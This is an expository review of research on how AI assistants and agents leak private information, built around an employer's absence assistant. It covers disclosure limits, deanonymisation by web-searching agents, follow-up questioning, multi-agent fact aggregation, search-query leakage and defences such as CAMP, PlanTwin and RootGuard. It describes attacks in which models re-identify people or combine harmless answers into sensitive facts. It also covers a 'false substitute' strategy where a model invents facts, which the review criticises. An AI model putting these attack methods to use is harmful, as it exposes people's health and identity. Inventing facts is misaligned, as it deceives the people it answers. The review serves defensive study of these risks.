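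When a limit allowed some detail, the models broke that limit in only 0.3% of their answers to these tasks, so a check for violations would have missed nearly all of the exposures. Searching for ages and ethnic terms would also have missed most of them, because in 62% of exposures a reader had to infer the attribute.

When Fujita and colleagues told the models that they could include specific details where relevant, exposure on tasks that didn't need the attribute rose from 38% to 75%. An employer who wants the assistant to share some facts should therefore say which tasks need them.

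### How reliable are the judges?

Eight people labelled 400 of the answers to check the judges. The GPT-4o judge chose the same level of detail as the human label for 86.7% of answers, and the Sonnet judge for 82.1%. Most disagreements were by one level. Correcting for these errors changed the reported violation rates by at most one percentage point.

Decisions about individual answers are less reliable. Of the 289 labelled answers that could have broken a limit, people judged that 24 did. The published scores imply that the GPT-4o judge caught about 14 of the 24 and wrongly flagged about 11 others. If the employer used such a judge to screen the assistant's replies, it would miss many violations. People find these decisions difficult too. On ten answers that all eight people labelled, pairs of labellers chose the same level only 57% of the time.

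The models are also inconsistent. Fujita and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B answer 1,000 prompts five times each, with some randomness. The average violation rates hardly changed, but for 25% of prompts with Llama and 14% with Qwen, some answers broke the limit and others didn't. An assistant that answers a question safely once may therefore not do so the next time.

Each PDC-Bench test protects one attribute in one answer, and nobody tries to trick the model or asks a follow-up question. The benchmark therefore doesn't test combinations of attributes or disclosure across several answers. Testing all pairs of the four attributes would have raised the cost from about $3,100 to $48,000. The benchmark also doesn't cover health, so its figures can only suggest how well the absence assistant would protect a diagnosis.

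### What k could mean for a sentence

Limits on detail don't account for how many people fit a description. An exact age of 100 is far more identifying than an exact age of 21, but both are at the same level of the generalisation hierarchy. k-anonymity does count people, but it needs a table of records, which a sentence doesn't provide.

*Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) defines k for a text as the number of people in a population who match all the details it contains about a person. If the population has n people and a proportion p of them match, k = n × p. Suppose a reply mentions a nurse with epilepsy in a town of 50,000. If 1% of the residents are nurses and 1% of those nurses have epilepsy, k = 50,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 5.

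The second percentage has to be the rate among nurses, not among all residents, because the characteristics may be related. Zheng and colleagues describe a model that used a 10% rate for social anxiety, although the writer of the text was also autistic and the rate among autistic people is 50%. This made its estimate of k five times too small. In their method, BRANCH, a language model first identifies which characteristics depend on which others, then estimates each percentage separately, and a program multiplies the results.

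Zheng and colleagues tested BRANCH on Reddit posts and chatbot conversations for which people had already calculated k from published statistics. The best version's estimate was within a factor of five of the human figure 73% of the time. Its Spearman correlation with the human figures, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.87 out of a possible 1. BRANCH is quite good at telling risky texts from safe ones, but it is too imprecise to enforce a minimum group size, because an estimate of 10 that is within a factor of five could mean anything from 2 to 50 people. The models also received a list of the personal details in each text, which an agent would have to find for itself.

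*Beyond Direct Identifiers* (Li, Yu and Hirschberg, 2026) uses a lighter version of BRANCH in a system that rewrites people's requests before sending them to an outside language model. Requests with more identifying details tended to receive lower estimates of k, with a Spearman correlation of −0.40. This is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because the method multiplies by another percentage for each detail it finds, so more details should lead to a smaller k even if every percentage is wrong. The paper calls the result a sanity check that was "expected by construction".

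The estimates have not been calibrated against real population statistics, so an estimate of 1,000 could mean roughly 1,000 people or only ten. When the method has too little information to estimate a population, it assumes 400 million English speakers. A text with unusual details that the model cannot assess may therefore look safe.

The choice of population is an even bigger problem for the absence assistant. "A woman in her sixties" fits millions of English speakers, but only one person in Department A. The employer can count matches in the staff list instead of estimating them, but somebody first has to translate each sentence into characteristics that the list contains. Even a large k would not protect Ruth if everyone who fitted the description were ill.

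In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) generated texts about fictional people whose characteristics came from US census records, and ran the texts through twelve anonymisation tools. A language model then tried to recover the details. The researchers counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as a name or address, or if fewer than five people in the US were likely to share the other details it recovered. No tool eliminated the risk of re-identification, which averaged 44% when the text gave identifiers in a standard form and 69% when it expressed them in unusual ways.

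### Finding people in sanitised text

An agent that redacts documents usually produces whole pages, which contain many more clues than a short reply. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker could learn from such text after several tools had sanitised it. The texts were patient descriptions from medical exam questions (the MedQA dataset) and real ChatGPT conversations.

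The attacker knew three randomly chosen facts about a person, worded differently from the original record. A search program looked for the sanitised record that best matched those facts. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then scored how much of the information in the person's original record was still in the sanitised one.

Microsoft's Azure tool, which blanks out names, dates and similar identifiers, left 74% of the information in the medical records available to the attacker. The search program found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 92% for unsanitised text. A more thorough method, in which GPT-4o repeatedly guessed personal attributes and rewrote the text to hide them, reduced the available information to 47% and correct matches to 54%.

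For comparison with the 74% figure, the three known facts alone gave away 20% of the information. Unsanitised records scored only 85%, because the search sometimes found the wrong person. The measure counts harmless facts as well as sensitive ones. Still, the tool removed only a small part of what an attacker could have learned from the original text.

Differential privacy protected information much better but made the text almost useless. Xin and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write artificial patient descriptions with differential privacy. Only 8–10% of the original information remained available. But a model that used these descriptions to answer the exam questions was right at most 42% of the time, compared with 69% with the originals and 44% with no description. A more capable model might write better artificial records. All these figures describe tools and models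 from 2025 or earlier.

Attackers have since gained better tools. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available models with web search to link six of 24 redacted interviews with scientists to specific publications. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that agents could outperform a classical matching method on Netflix viewing records. With the fewest clues, the agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for the classical method.

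*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) reports a larger test with known answers. Wen and Li generated 822 interviews from public information about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit, and removed the names. The best models identified 47–48% of the people by searching the web. Wen and Li then masked place names, organisations and other named entities in 143 interviews that at least one model had solved. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, still identified 85.3% of these people, compared with 97.2% before the masking. A role, a project and a period of time can identify someone even if the text names nothing. Everyone in the test had a public presence online, so the rates would probably be lower for the general population.

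Wen and Li also told the models not to identify anyone, which reduced the average success rate on the 143 interviews from 75% to 22%. But 58% of the answers that withheld the name still gave distinguishing details about the person. One described a research fellow in biochemical engineering and named two institutions where the person had worked. Like the description of the special-education teacher, this follows the literal instruction but gives a reader enough detail to work out what was withheld.

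### Can an employer rely on the rule?

Instructions prevent most violations, but these results do not support relying on a model to keep every free-text reply within the permitted level of detail. For an attribute such as ethnicity, instructions may be good enough for some purposes. They are least dependable when a question is about the protected fact itself or when everyday details reveal it, and both are common with illness. An automatic judge could catch some failures, but the best evidence so far suggests it would miss many.

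The group-of-three rule avoids these failures for simple counts because an ordinary program can apply it. For free-text explanations, the employer would do better to follow Sweeney's suggestion and coarsen the records first, so that the assistant's files show only that Ruth was on approved leave.

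## Experiments on several answers: what follow-up questions and combined replies reveal

A manager who hears that Ruth is on approved leave may well ask a follow-up question, such as when she will be back or whether she can take a call. The assistant then has to stay vague a second time, and the manager may already have noticed the first vague answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Say Something Else*, measured how much such ordinary follow-up questions reveal.

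### Two rounds of follow-up questions

Xiao and colleagues ran 792 scenarios with seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In each scenario, a language model writes messages for a user who wants to keep something private. For example, the user has a job interview and needs to ask a supervisor for time off. DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the supervisor and replies to the first and second messages, with no instruction to look for secrets. It also plays an adversary, which reads the conversation and guesses the private facts.

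Each model worked under four instructions. With no protection, it replied as if the user had no privacy concerns. Under suppression, it could not mention the private fact or hint that it was withholding anything. Under generalisation, it had to use vague but true language, such as "a health matter". Under the fourth, it had to replace the fact with a specific false one, such as a training session instead of the interview. Xiao and colleagues call this pseudonymisation, but that word usually means replacing names with codes, so "false substitute" is clearer here.

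| Instruction | Exact recovery after the first message | Exact recovery after two follow-ups | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 27.4% | 33.6% | 6.2 |
| Suppression | 9.6% | 17.9% | 8.3 |
| Generalisation | 13.7% | 25.5% | 11.8 |
| False substitute | 15.2% | 19.1% | 3.9 |

Testing only single messages would have missed almost half of the leakage under suppression and generalisation. The largest rise for any model was 17.7 points, for Gemini 3.1 Pro under generalisation. The paper's abstract gives this figure as 16.3, but the text and the table of results by model both give 17.7.

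Xiao and colleagues describe false substitutes as the most robust strategy under follow-up questions, and leakage did rise least with that strategy. But suppression had the lowest leakage both before and after the extra questions. The only change in the ranking was that generalisation fell from second place to third. The final level of leakage is the relevant figure for an employer who wants to know how often an illness would be revealed.

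The choice of instruction also mattered much less than the scenario. It accounted for only 1.0% of the variation in the researchers' combined score for privacy and usefulness, while differences between scenarios accounted for 98.4%. Some requests reveal their reason however the model words them. Xiao and colleagues mention a patient who asks for flexible hours during chemotherapy. An absence assistant would have to handle similar requests every week.

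### Why a vague answer invites questions

Xiao and colleagues attribute the rises to how evasive the replies sound. A judge model rated how natural each conversation seemed, from 1 to 5. False substitutes scored 4.35, about the same as unprotected replies, while suppression scored 3.64 and generalisation 3.41. On this account, people notice that something is missing and ask more pointed questions, and the model gradually reveals more of the truth. For example, a manager told that Ruth has "a health matter" might ask whether it will affect next month's rota, and the assistant might reply that she will need every Thursday off.

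The explanation is plausible, but the experiment partly assumes it. The simulated recipient was instructed to check whether the reply had met its need. It had to ask again if the reply was vague or evasive, and could move on to another topic if the reply was clear. Real managers may behave similarly, but these results cannot show how often they do.

The scenarios also concern one person with one secret, so a vague answer is itself a clue. It would reveal less if the assistant said "on leave" for every absence.

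### Giving a false answer instead

False substitutes kept conversations more useful than suppression or generalisation did. They scored 0.94 for usefulness on a scale where 1 is best, compared with 0.82 for suppression and 0.81 for generalisation. When Xiao and colleagues multiplied usefulness by privacy, false substitutes came first and generalisation came last, scoring worse than no protection at all. This ranking depends on how much weight privacy gets, and suppression came out very slightly ahead in a weighted average that gave privacy 70% of the weight.

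False substitutes also revealed more than suppression did about the kind of secret being hidden. After the follow-ups, the adversary identified at least the right category in 35.4% of cases, against 25.9% under suppression. This is probably because the substitute comes from the same area of life as the truth, so someone who reads a false salary can still learn that the secret is about salary.

Xiao and colleagues defend false substitutes against the objection that they are lies, calling them "disclosure management" and arguing that users have a right to control what others learn about them. For example, a manager who approves time off has to plan cover but doesn't need to know the reason. They limit the method to facts about the user and exclude medical, legal and safety-critical settings where the recipient needs the truth.

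Their comparisons are weaker than the argument. They liken a false substitute to telling a manager "I have a personal appointment" instead of mentioning therapy. But that statement is true, so it is generalisation. A false substitute would be claiming to be on a training course, which many people would call a lie. They also point out that European data protection law recognises pseudonymisation, but the law uses that term for processing data so that nobody can link them to a person without separately held information, which is different from telling somebody something untrue.

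The paper's worked example breaks the rule about facts concerning the user. Someone asks their partner about a colleague, James Peterson, who is in trouble for sharing confidential information. The model replies that the partner has mixed up the names and that it was Michael Torres, then invents a different offence and a milder punishment. The paper rates this the best of the four replies, with full marks for privacy, usefulness and naturalness, even though it could falsely accuse a real person named Michael Torres.

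False substitutes are even harder to justify for the absence assistant. It answers questions about Ruth on her employer's behalf rather than hers, so it falls outside the limits that Xiao and colleagues set. The people it answers can also check its claims. If it says that Ruth is on a course, a manager may ask her how the course went, whereas the simulated recipients knew only what they learned in the conversation. Once managers learned that the assistant sometimes invents reasons, they would have little reason to believe its absence figures either.

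### Harmless facts from several agents

In those conversations, one model had the whole secret and tried to protect it, but a secret can also come out when no single agent has all of it. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives the example of a business with three agents. One has the name behind each customer number, another has each customer's purchases, and the third has information about insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and is probably worried about his heart.

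The researchers built 119 scenarios in which an attacker had to combine facts from several agents. Some combinations revealed something sensitive and others something harmless. The attacker, a Qwen3-32B model, questioned one agent at a time and saw each answer before asking the next question. It also received a correct plan. For example, to find out who had flown to Honolulu at the company's expense, the plan was to collect the staff numbers for the flight, then the payment methods, then the names and departments, and finally the approvals.

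Supplying the plan makes the results an approximate upper bound on leakage. A real attacker would have to discover which agent holds which facts and how they fit together, and would sometimes fail. The bound applies only to planning, though, because a more capable attacker might carry out the same plan better than Qwen3-32B did.

Patil and colleagues tested six defences with three models in the role of the defending agents. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed, and the second is the share of harmless scenarios in which the questioner succeeded:

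| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Reasoning with a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8% / 76.4% | 33.7% / 67.3% | 75.9% / 64.4% |
| Reasoning with the list and earlier questions | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Reasoning about the asker's aim | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
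| Several votes by the same agent | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| Shared voting by all the agents | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

Plain reasoning was even less protective than its block rates of 31% and 34% indicate. Against Qwen3-32B, the attacker succeeded in 68.9% of both the sensitive and the harmless scenarios. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded in 65.9% of both. Neither model seems to have distinguished between the two kinds of question. Any failure by the attacker counted as a block, so many of the "blocked" attempts may have been ordinary mistakes.

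Telling the agents about earlier questions helped surprisingly little. Only GPT-5 made good use of the list and the history, and Qwen3-32B did slightly worse with both than with neither. The paper's abstract gives about 39% for reasoning alone, but that is Gemini's figure with the list and the history. Unlike an auditing program, a language model with a record of past questions still has to infer how they are connected.

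The fourth defence prompts the agent to consider the whole series of questions before answering, and to infer what the other party seems to want. If that party appears to be collecting most of a sensitive combination, the agent refuses. This blocked 89–97% of the sensitive attempts, but the success rate on harmless requests fell to 53–62%.

With shared voting, the agents pool their records of what the questioner has asked each of them, and one vote against answering blocks the reply. The shared record has the same advantage as one audit log for all managers. Shared voting blocked 86–90% of sensitive questions, while harmless questions succeeded 66–70% of the time. However, the agents both blocked the sensitive question and allowed the harmless one in only 53–62% of matched pairs.

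The best defences also depended on instructions that named the sensitive combination in each scenario and said that giving out only part of it was acceptable. An employer could warn the assistant about Ruth's department and age, but could not list every set of facts that identifies somebody. Giving out part of a combination is also unsafe if a colleague already knows the rest.

### What an agent's searches reveal

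An agent can also leak information to someone who never speaks to it. Suppose the absence assistant reads Ruth's file and then searches online for the opening hours of nearby dialysis units to plan her Thursdays. The company that runs the search engine receives that query, perhaps minutes after one that named Ruth's employer.

In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) built 1,001 research tasks to measure this risk. Each task is a chain of questions, and most chains need both a company's internal documents and the web. In one example, an agent searches twice for the 2020 growth in online traffic at Lee's Market, a fictional retailer. An internal document gives the figure as 15%. The next question depends on that number, so the agent puts "15%" into a search about something else. An observer who sees only the three searches can guess where the number came from.

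The observer in the experiment was a language model that saw every web search but no documents or answers. Gurung and colleagues counted a leak when the observer could answer a private question, or state a private fact without being asked, at least partly correctly. Six models leaked in between 9.7% (Gemma 4 31B) and 42.9% (GPT-OSS-20B) of tasks. When only fully correct private facts stated unprompted counted, the range was 2.3% to 14.6%. Gemma 4 also solved the most tasks, so doing well on them does not require searches that leak more.

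Asking the models to be careful had uneven effects. A warning about leaks reduced Gemma 4's rate from 9.7% to 1.9% but left that of another model, StepFun 3.5 Flash, at about 40%. Training made a bigger difference, for better or worse:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Tasks solved | Tasks with a leak | Web searches per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Trained only to solve tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
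| Trained to solve tasks and avoid leaks | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

The model trained only on the tasks learned to search more than the original, which gave the observer more to combine. The privacy-trained model also searched more, but it named the company in 16.8% of its searches, compared with 42.9% for the original.

The privacy training penalised combinations as well as individual searches. A classifier estimates the probability P that a set of searches reveals a private fact. When the agent sends a new batch of searches w, which brings the recent total to W, the penalty is the larger of

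max(0, P(w) − 0.5) and max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5)).

Suppose the earlier searches have a probability of 0.3, the new batch has 0.4 on its own, and all of them together have 0.8. The first expression is zero, because the new batch looks harmless on its own. The second is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, because the new batch is revealing when combined with the earlier searches. The trained model leaked in 15.1% of tasks with only the first penalty, 14.5% with only the penalty for what batches added in combination, and 6.5% with the full method.

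This resembles query auditing, but the classifier estimates the risk instead of calculating it. It caught only about three-quarters of the leaks in its test data, so the method offers no guarantee.

A much simpler defence also worked well. Gurung and colleagues removed the company's name from each search, along with any other names or figures that a standard program had found in the internal documents. This reduced the original model's leakage from 34.0% to 11.6% without reducing the number of tasks it solved. Word filters caught few violations in PDC-Bench, where models described private facts in other words. Search queries are easier to filter because they are short and often repeat the exact name or number.

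Gurung and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test. The observer sees every search for a task in order, with no other users' searches mixed in, and the researchers discarded questions that an agent could research without using the private answer. However, a stronger observer, Claude Opus 4.7, detected leaks by the original model in 52.0% of 100 tasks, while the usual observer detected them in 38.3% of the same tasks.

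### Does leakage keep growing?

These experiments suggest that risk increases as an agent says more. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, October 2026) studied teams of agents working on business, financial, medical and legal tasks, and tracked one protected value in each of 970 runs. The value had appeared in the agents' messages, logs or other output in 2% of runs after one turn, and in 32% (311 runs) after 20 turns.

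| Turns | Runs in which the value first appeared | Average per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 2–3 | 188 | 94 |
| 4–5 | 16 | 8 |
| 6–10 | 19 | 4 |
| 11–20 | 69 | 7 |

About 60% of first disclosures came in the second and third turns, and Ogundoyin and Ikram found no evidence of sustained accumulation. But more than a fifth came after turn ten, when the rate per turn was higher than in turns six to ten. A test that stopped after five turns would have missed 28% of the runs that eventually leaked.

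The timing of disclosures may also reflect the script more than the agents. Each turn after the opening task followed one of several scripted types, such as handing over work or explaining a decision. Agents disclosed the value in 26% of the turns that asked them to confirm something, but in less than 3% of turns of every other type. About 85% of first disclosures happened in these confirmation turns, so a script that placed them later would probably have produced later disclosures. A manager can ask "So these are hospital appointments?" at any point in a conversation. The assistant therefore needs to treat a request to confirm a guess as a request for the fact itself.

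Leakage did keep growing in a much longer simulation by Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*. They gave each of 300 simulated users 24 personal characteristics and had them talk to a support agent over 80 sessions. Every five sessions, a model tried to infer the characteristics from the agent's complete record of the user. By the later sessions, the model could infer more about users whose agent could consult its memory during conversations, and this gap generally widened over time.

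Kaneko and colleagues traced the growth to a loop. The agent stores a hint, such as a mention of changing shifts, and treats it as true in a later session. The user confirms it, perhaps adding a detail, or doesn't correct it, and the agent records it in its next summary. The hint gradually becomes an exact fact. Users could not easily prevent this by refusing to discuss a subject. Those with a disability declined to discuss it more often than those without one, and a refusal moved the model's next guess towards disability. An auditor that refuses only when the true answer is sensitive also reveals information by refusing.

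Instructing the agent never to state or assume personal characteristics reduced leakage to about the level without memory, and the agent kept most of the improvement in quality. These results concern what users tell an agent, whereas Ogundoyin and Ikram studied what agents pass on, so both findings can be right. The loop would affect the absence assistant if staff reported their own absences to it. Its file on Ruth would then reveal more over the years, even if she never named her illness.

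### Values stated and values inferred

The finding of no sustained accumulation and the proofs that safe answers can combine into an unsafe one mostly concern different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. Ogundoyin and Ikram count a value as disclosed only if an agent writes it, either in the original words or in a paraphrase. In the conversation that exposed Ruth, the assistant said "two" and then "one". Neither reply states that Ruth is ill, so this method would have recorded no disclosure. The early peak in their count is therefore not evidence for or against leaks through differencing.

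Ogundoyin and Ikram also tested separately whether a model could infer the protected value from material that did not state it. The model worked from one channel, from two channels together, or from what two agents had seen. In 179,098 attempts, it appeared to succeed 550 times, but they checked these by hand and rejected them all. In many cases the model had settled on a wrong value, and in 60 cases one agent had seen the true value in plain text, so there was nothing to infer.

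This is good evidence that combining agents' messages does not routinely reveal secrets. But the result depends on what information was available to combine. Many of the protected values were items such as account numbers and dates of birth, which nobody can deduce from other facts. The test also combined at most two sources, and its questions were not chosen to support an inference. Patil and colleagues instead used facts that could be combined to infer a protected value, and an attacker who knew which ones to collect. Against two models using plain reasoning, that attacker succeeded about two-thirds of the time.

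The company's absence counts are more like Patil and colleagues' scenarios, because the groups overlap and managers choose the questions, so the proofs are a better guide to them than the 179,098 failed attempts. In conversations about one person's absence, the greater danger may be that the assistant confirms a good guess.

### Checking who receives a value

Ogundoyin and Ikram mainly studied where a value goes after an agent has disclosed it. They ran the same 485 scenarios with teams of two to ten agents. The share of scenarios with an unauthorised disclosure stayed between 61% and 63%. But in 34–52% of scenarios, the larger teams passed the value to an agent that was not in the two-agent team. Nobody had attacked these systems, and the agents were passing on information in the course of their work.

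The RECONS defence checks each message before it arrives. It looks for protected values and, where it can identify the recipient, checks whether that recipient is allowed to see them. If not, it disguises, rewrites or removes them. This suits a workplace, where the personnel department may need Ruth's diagnosis and her manager may not.

In tests on 405 scenarios, RECONS let through 29% of the values that should have been hidden. Without a filter, 97% got through, and a filter that deleted every value it detected let through 28%. RECONS kept 94% of the permitted disclosures, while the deleting filter kept 21%, but these two percentages are based on only 303 permitted cases from ten scenarios.

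Almost all the remaining leaks occurred because the detector did not recognise the value. In early tests, pattern-based detectors found 85% of values such as names and addresses, but only 36% of those that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as a medical complaint. A language model added as a further check found 39 of 40 sample disclosures. However, it has to read every message, and the only sign of Ruth's illness may be a remark about Thursdays.

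RECONS also checks for a protected value in one message at a time, so it would let both "two" and "one" through. Lahjouji and Colaco conclude that leaks from combined facts and leaks from inferences across sessions are the least protected risks in agents that handle data. Of the mechanisms they reviewed, only information-flow control covers both risks. It labels each piece of data and applies that label to anything the agent derives from it. The labels could show that both counts came from Department A's health records, but somebody would still have to write the rule that blocks the second count.

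## Experiments on agents that account for earlier answers

A rule can block the second count only if the system keeps some record of the first. Since late 2025, several research groups have built systems that keep such a record. Some list the details already disclosed or count each one towards a limit. Others store a disguised copy of the data and answer every question from it, or train a model to recognise a suspicious series of questions. Most of these systems protect a user's data from an outside company that runs a language model, whereas the absence assistant has to protect records from the managers who question it. In both cases, however, somebody can collect a series of messages and combine them.

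### Scoring the details in a conversation

When a person chats with an assistant that runs on another company's model, the whole conversation usually goes to that company again with every new message. A name in one message, an employer in the next and an illness in a third therefore end up side by side. Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, describes a program that sits between the user and the model and keeps a register of the kinds of personal detail that have appeared. Each kind has a weight, such as 0.3 for an employer, 0.5 for a place, 0.6 for a name and 0.85 for a medical condition. After each message, CAMP calculates the score

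Σ w(v) · (1 + 0.3 · d(v)),

where w(v) is the weight of detail v and d(v) is the number of other kinds of detail in the conversation. A name alone scores 0.6. Adding a town raises the score to (0.6 + 0.5) × 1.3 = 1.43, and adding an employer raises it to (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.3) × 1.6 = 2.24. When the score reaches a threshold, which was 2 in the main test, CAMP replaces the details throughout the conversation with invented ones. It changes them back in the model's reply, so the user sees the real names. It always blocks a few items, such as credit card numbers.

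The score measures how many kinds of detail have appeared, not how many people match them. A name and a medical condition together score only (0.6 + 0.85) × 1.3 = 1.89, so CAMP would send "Ruth has epilepsy" unchanged if the conversation contained nothing else.

Panjwani tested CAMP on four invented conversations of seven to ten messages, about health, hiring, finance and everyday matters. A filter that checked each message separately passed on three to six kinds of detail per conversation, while CAMP reportedly passed on none. But CAMP forwards messages unchanged until the score reaches the threshold, which happened between turns 2 and 5. By then the company had already received everything the user had mentioned, and it could compare the original messages with the rewritten ones to work out who the invented people stood for. CAMP and the filter both use Presidio to find personal details,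 though CAMP adds some extra patterns. A filter that masked everything Presidio detected would presumably have protected the early messages better.

The effect on usefulness is unclear. Panjwani reports that the model's replies remained coherent but gives no measurements. CAMP also replaces salaries with random ones in a realistic range, so mortgage advice could be coherent but wrong.

The absence assistant could not use CAMP's remedy, because nobody can rewrite what a manager has already read. It could use the score to decide when to stop answering, but this would not prevent differencing, because the replies "two" and "one" contain no personal details and would add nothing to the score.

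### A disclosure budget for each file

In *PLANTWIN*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) address a similar concern about outside companies. A business may want a powerful cloud model to plan work on its files without letting the model read them. Their system, PlanTwin, uses a program on the business's computer to describe each file in a fixed vocabulary that covers its type (one of six, such as code or document), role (such as "authentication module"), sensitivity (low, restricted or high), age (today, recent or stale) and size (small, medium or large). The cloud model replies with a plan, such as a security audit of file 17, and the local program carries it out.

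These descriptions are a form of generalisation, and PlanTwin also suppresses names, file paths and passwords. But a combination of coarse details can still identify a file, so PlanTwin keeps a running total of what has been revealed about each one. Revealing the kind of file adds 0.5 to the total, revealing its sensitivity or a label for its contents adds 1, revealing its role adds 2, and revealing a link to another file adds 3. Repeating a detail adds nothing. If a new detail would take a file over its limit, the program withholds it.

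PlanTwin made the plans only slightly less useful. Yu and colleagues scored plans from 0 to 1 by comparing their steps with the expected ones. On 60 invented tasks, one cloud model scored 0.808 with PlanTwin and 0.843 with the full files. It scored 0.887 with a standard filter that removed only personal details and passwords, but the filter let through 16.5% of the sensitive items.

The researchers also ran 58 of the tasks in a row without resetting the budgets. Average plan quality was 0.767, compared with 0.773 when every task started with a fresh budget. Some types of task changed much more than the average. Quality fell from 0.753 to 0.520 for coding tasks and from 1.000 to 0.833 for data pipelines, where several tasks used the same files, but rose for document review and security incidents. Each type had only about six tasks, so some of these changes may be due to chance. By the end,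 the budgets were used up, and PlanTwin had left eight files out of its descriptions altogether.

### What PlanTwin's leakage measures count

PlanTwin had a perfect score for non-disclosure, which means that none of the passwords, names and other sensitive items in the files appeared in what the cloud model received. The score reflects only whether the items themselves appeared, not what the model could infer from the descriptions. It stayed perfect even when the researchers switched off the step that coarsens exact values.

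A second measure, normalised leakage, is the share of the budget that PlanTwin has used, based on what it deducts for its disclosures. It rose from 0.61 for single tasks to 1 in the long session. The measure doesn't show how much anyone learned from the disclosures.

An attack in the same paper shows how much the descriptions can reveal. The attacker saw one description and had to choose the matching file from 15 candidates:

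| What the attacker used | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 6.6% |
| Kind of file | 33.5% |
| Kind and role | 78.6% |
| Kind, role, contents and sensitivity | 94.1% |

None of these identifications would have lowered the non-disclosure score. Yu and colleagues conclude that the budget is essential, but they ran the attack only without it, so their experiment doesn't measure how much protection it provides.

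The PlanTwin paper also offers a proof that the budget keeps every file within a group of similar ones. If a file starts with N possible matches and its budget is τ, at least N · e^(−τ) should remain. The proof requires each detail to use up at least the natural logarithm of the number of values it can take. The kind of file can take six values, so it should use up about 1.8, but PlanTwin deducts 0.5.

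Larger deductions from the budget would not repair the proof, because it also assumes that revealing a detail with b possible values leaves at least 1/b of the candidates. This is true if the candidates are evenly divided among the values, but not in general. Age band has two values in Department A, so the proof implies that at least 2.5 of the five people remain after it is revealed. But if the assistant reveals that the person is over 60, only Ruth remains. The budget therefore does not guarantee protection for unusual files or people, who need it most.

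A safer program would count the remaining candidates before each disclosure and stop answering when fewer than k would be left. This would extend k-anonymity from a single table to a series of answers. Yu and colleagues mentioned the idea as a possible improvement but did not build it. The program would also have to make sure that refusing to answer did not itself reveal that somebody was unusual.

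### Answering everything from one noisy copy

The earlier comparison of fresh and stored noise by Anshumaan and colleagues was a test of their system, RootGuard. It is designed for an agent that sends a patient's measurements to an outside diagnostic service, and works as follows:

1. The agent identifies the original measurements, which the researchers call roots.
2. It divides the normal range of each measurement into 1,000 evenly spaced values.
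3. It divides a privacy budget among the measurements, giving a larger share, and so less noise, to those that affect the diagnosis most.
4. It adds noise to each measurement once and stores the results.
5. It answers every later request from the stored values.

For example, doctors estimate the risk of liver scarring from a patient's age, platelet count and two liver enzymes. RootGuard adds noise to these four numbers. If the service later asks for the ratio of the two enzymes, or for something nobody anticipated, the agent calculates it from the noisy numbers. However many requests the service makes, it cannot learn more than it could from the four noisy numbers, so RootGuard doesn't need to analyse earlier questions.

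Adding new noise to each calculated value would be risky even if the service never repeated a request. Suppose a measurement x lies between 1 and 100 and the service asks for 1/x. When x is near 1, a small change in x changes 1/x greatly, so noise that looks sufficient for 1/x may hide very little about x. Anshumaan and colleagues show that this can make the privacy loss about 100 times as large as the stated ε.

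RootGuard's guarantee is weaker than ordinary differential privacy in one important respect. It uses metric differential privacy, in which protection depends on the distance between two values:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε · d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

Here d(x, x′) is the number of steps between the values x and x′. With ε = 0.1, an output can be at most about 1.1 times as likely for one value as for its neighbour. For values 100 steps apart, about a tenth of the range, the guarantee allows a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The guarantee therefore hides the exact measurement but not its approximate size. This is deliberate, since the service needs to reach the right diagnosis, but the absence assistant has to keep the diagnosis secret.

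### The cost in accuracy

Anshumaan and colleagues measured accuracy on eight medical indices, using 200 patients for each. The table shows the results for ε = 0.1 when the service requested each measurement twice before making its diagnosis. If there are three risk categories, being off by one category counts as half an error in the risk category.

| | Fresh noise in every reply | RootGuard |
|---|---|---|
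| Average error in the medical index | 20.3% | 7.8% |
| Error in the risk category | 15.7% | 7.0% |

The losses varied widely between conditions. RootGuard's error in the risk category was 19.0% for insulin resistance and 1.0% for anaemia. Its error also grew with stronger privacy settings. At ε = 0.01, the average error in the indices was 48.3% with RootGuard and 112.6% with fresh noise.

RootGuard was more accurate in this test because it could use the budget for the repeated requests to reduce the noise in its stored values. The lower noise also helps an attacker, who sees the same numbers as the diagnostic service. The reconstruction tests instead used the same amount of noise per value for both methods. After 16 requests, the attacker's estimates were 3.6 to 5 times as accurate against fresh noise as against stored values. But with equal noise, a stored value is no more accurate for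 the user than a single fresh one. The two results therefore do not show that RootGuard can provide its full gain in accuracy and its full protection against reconstruction at the same time.

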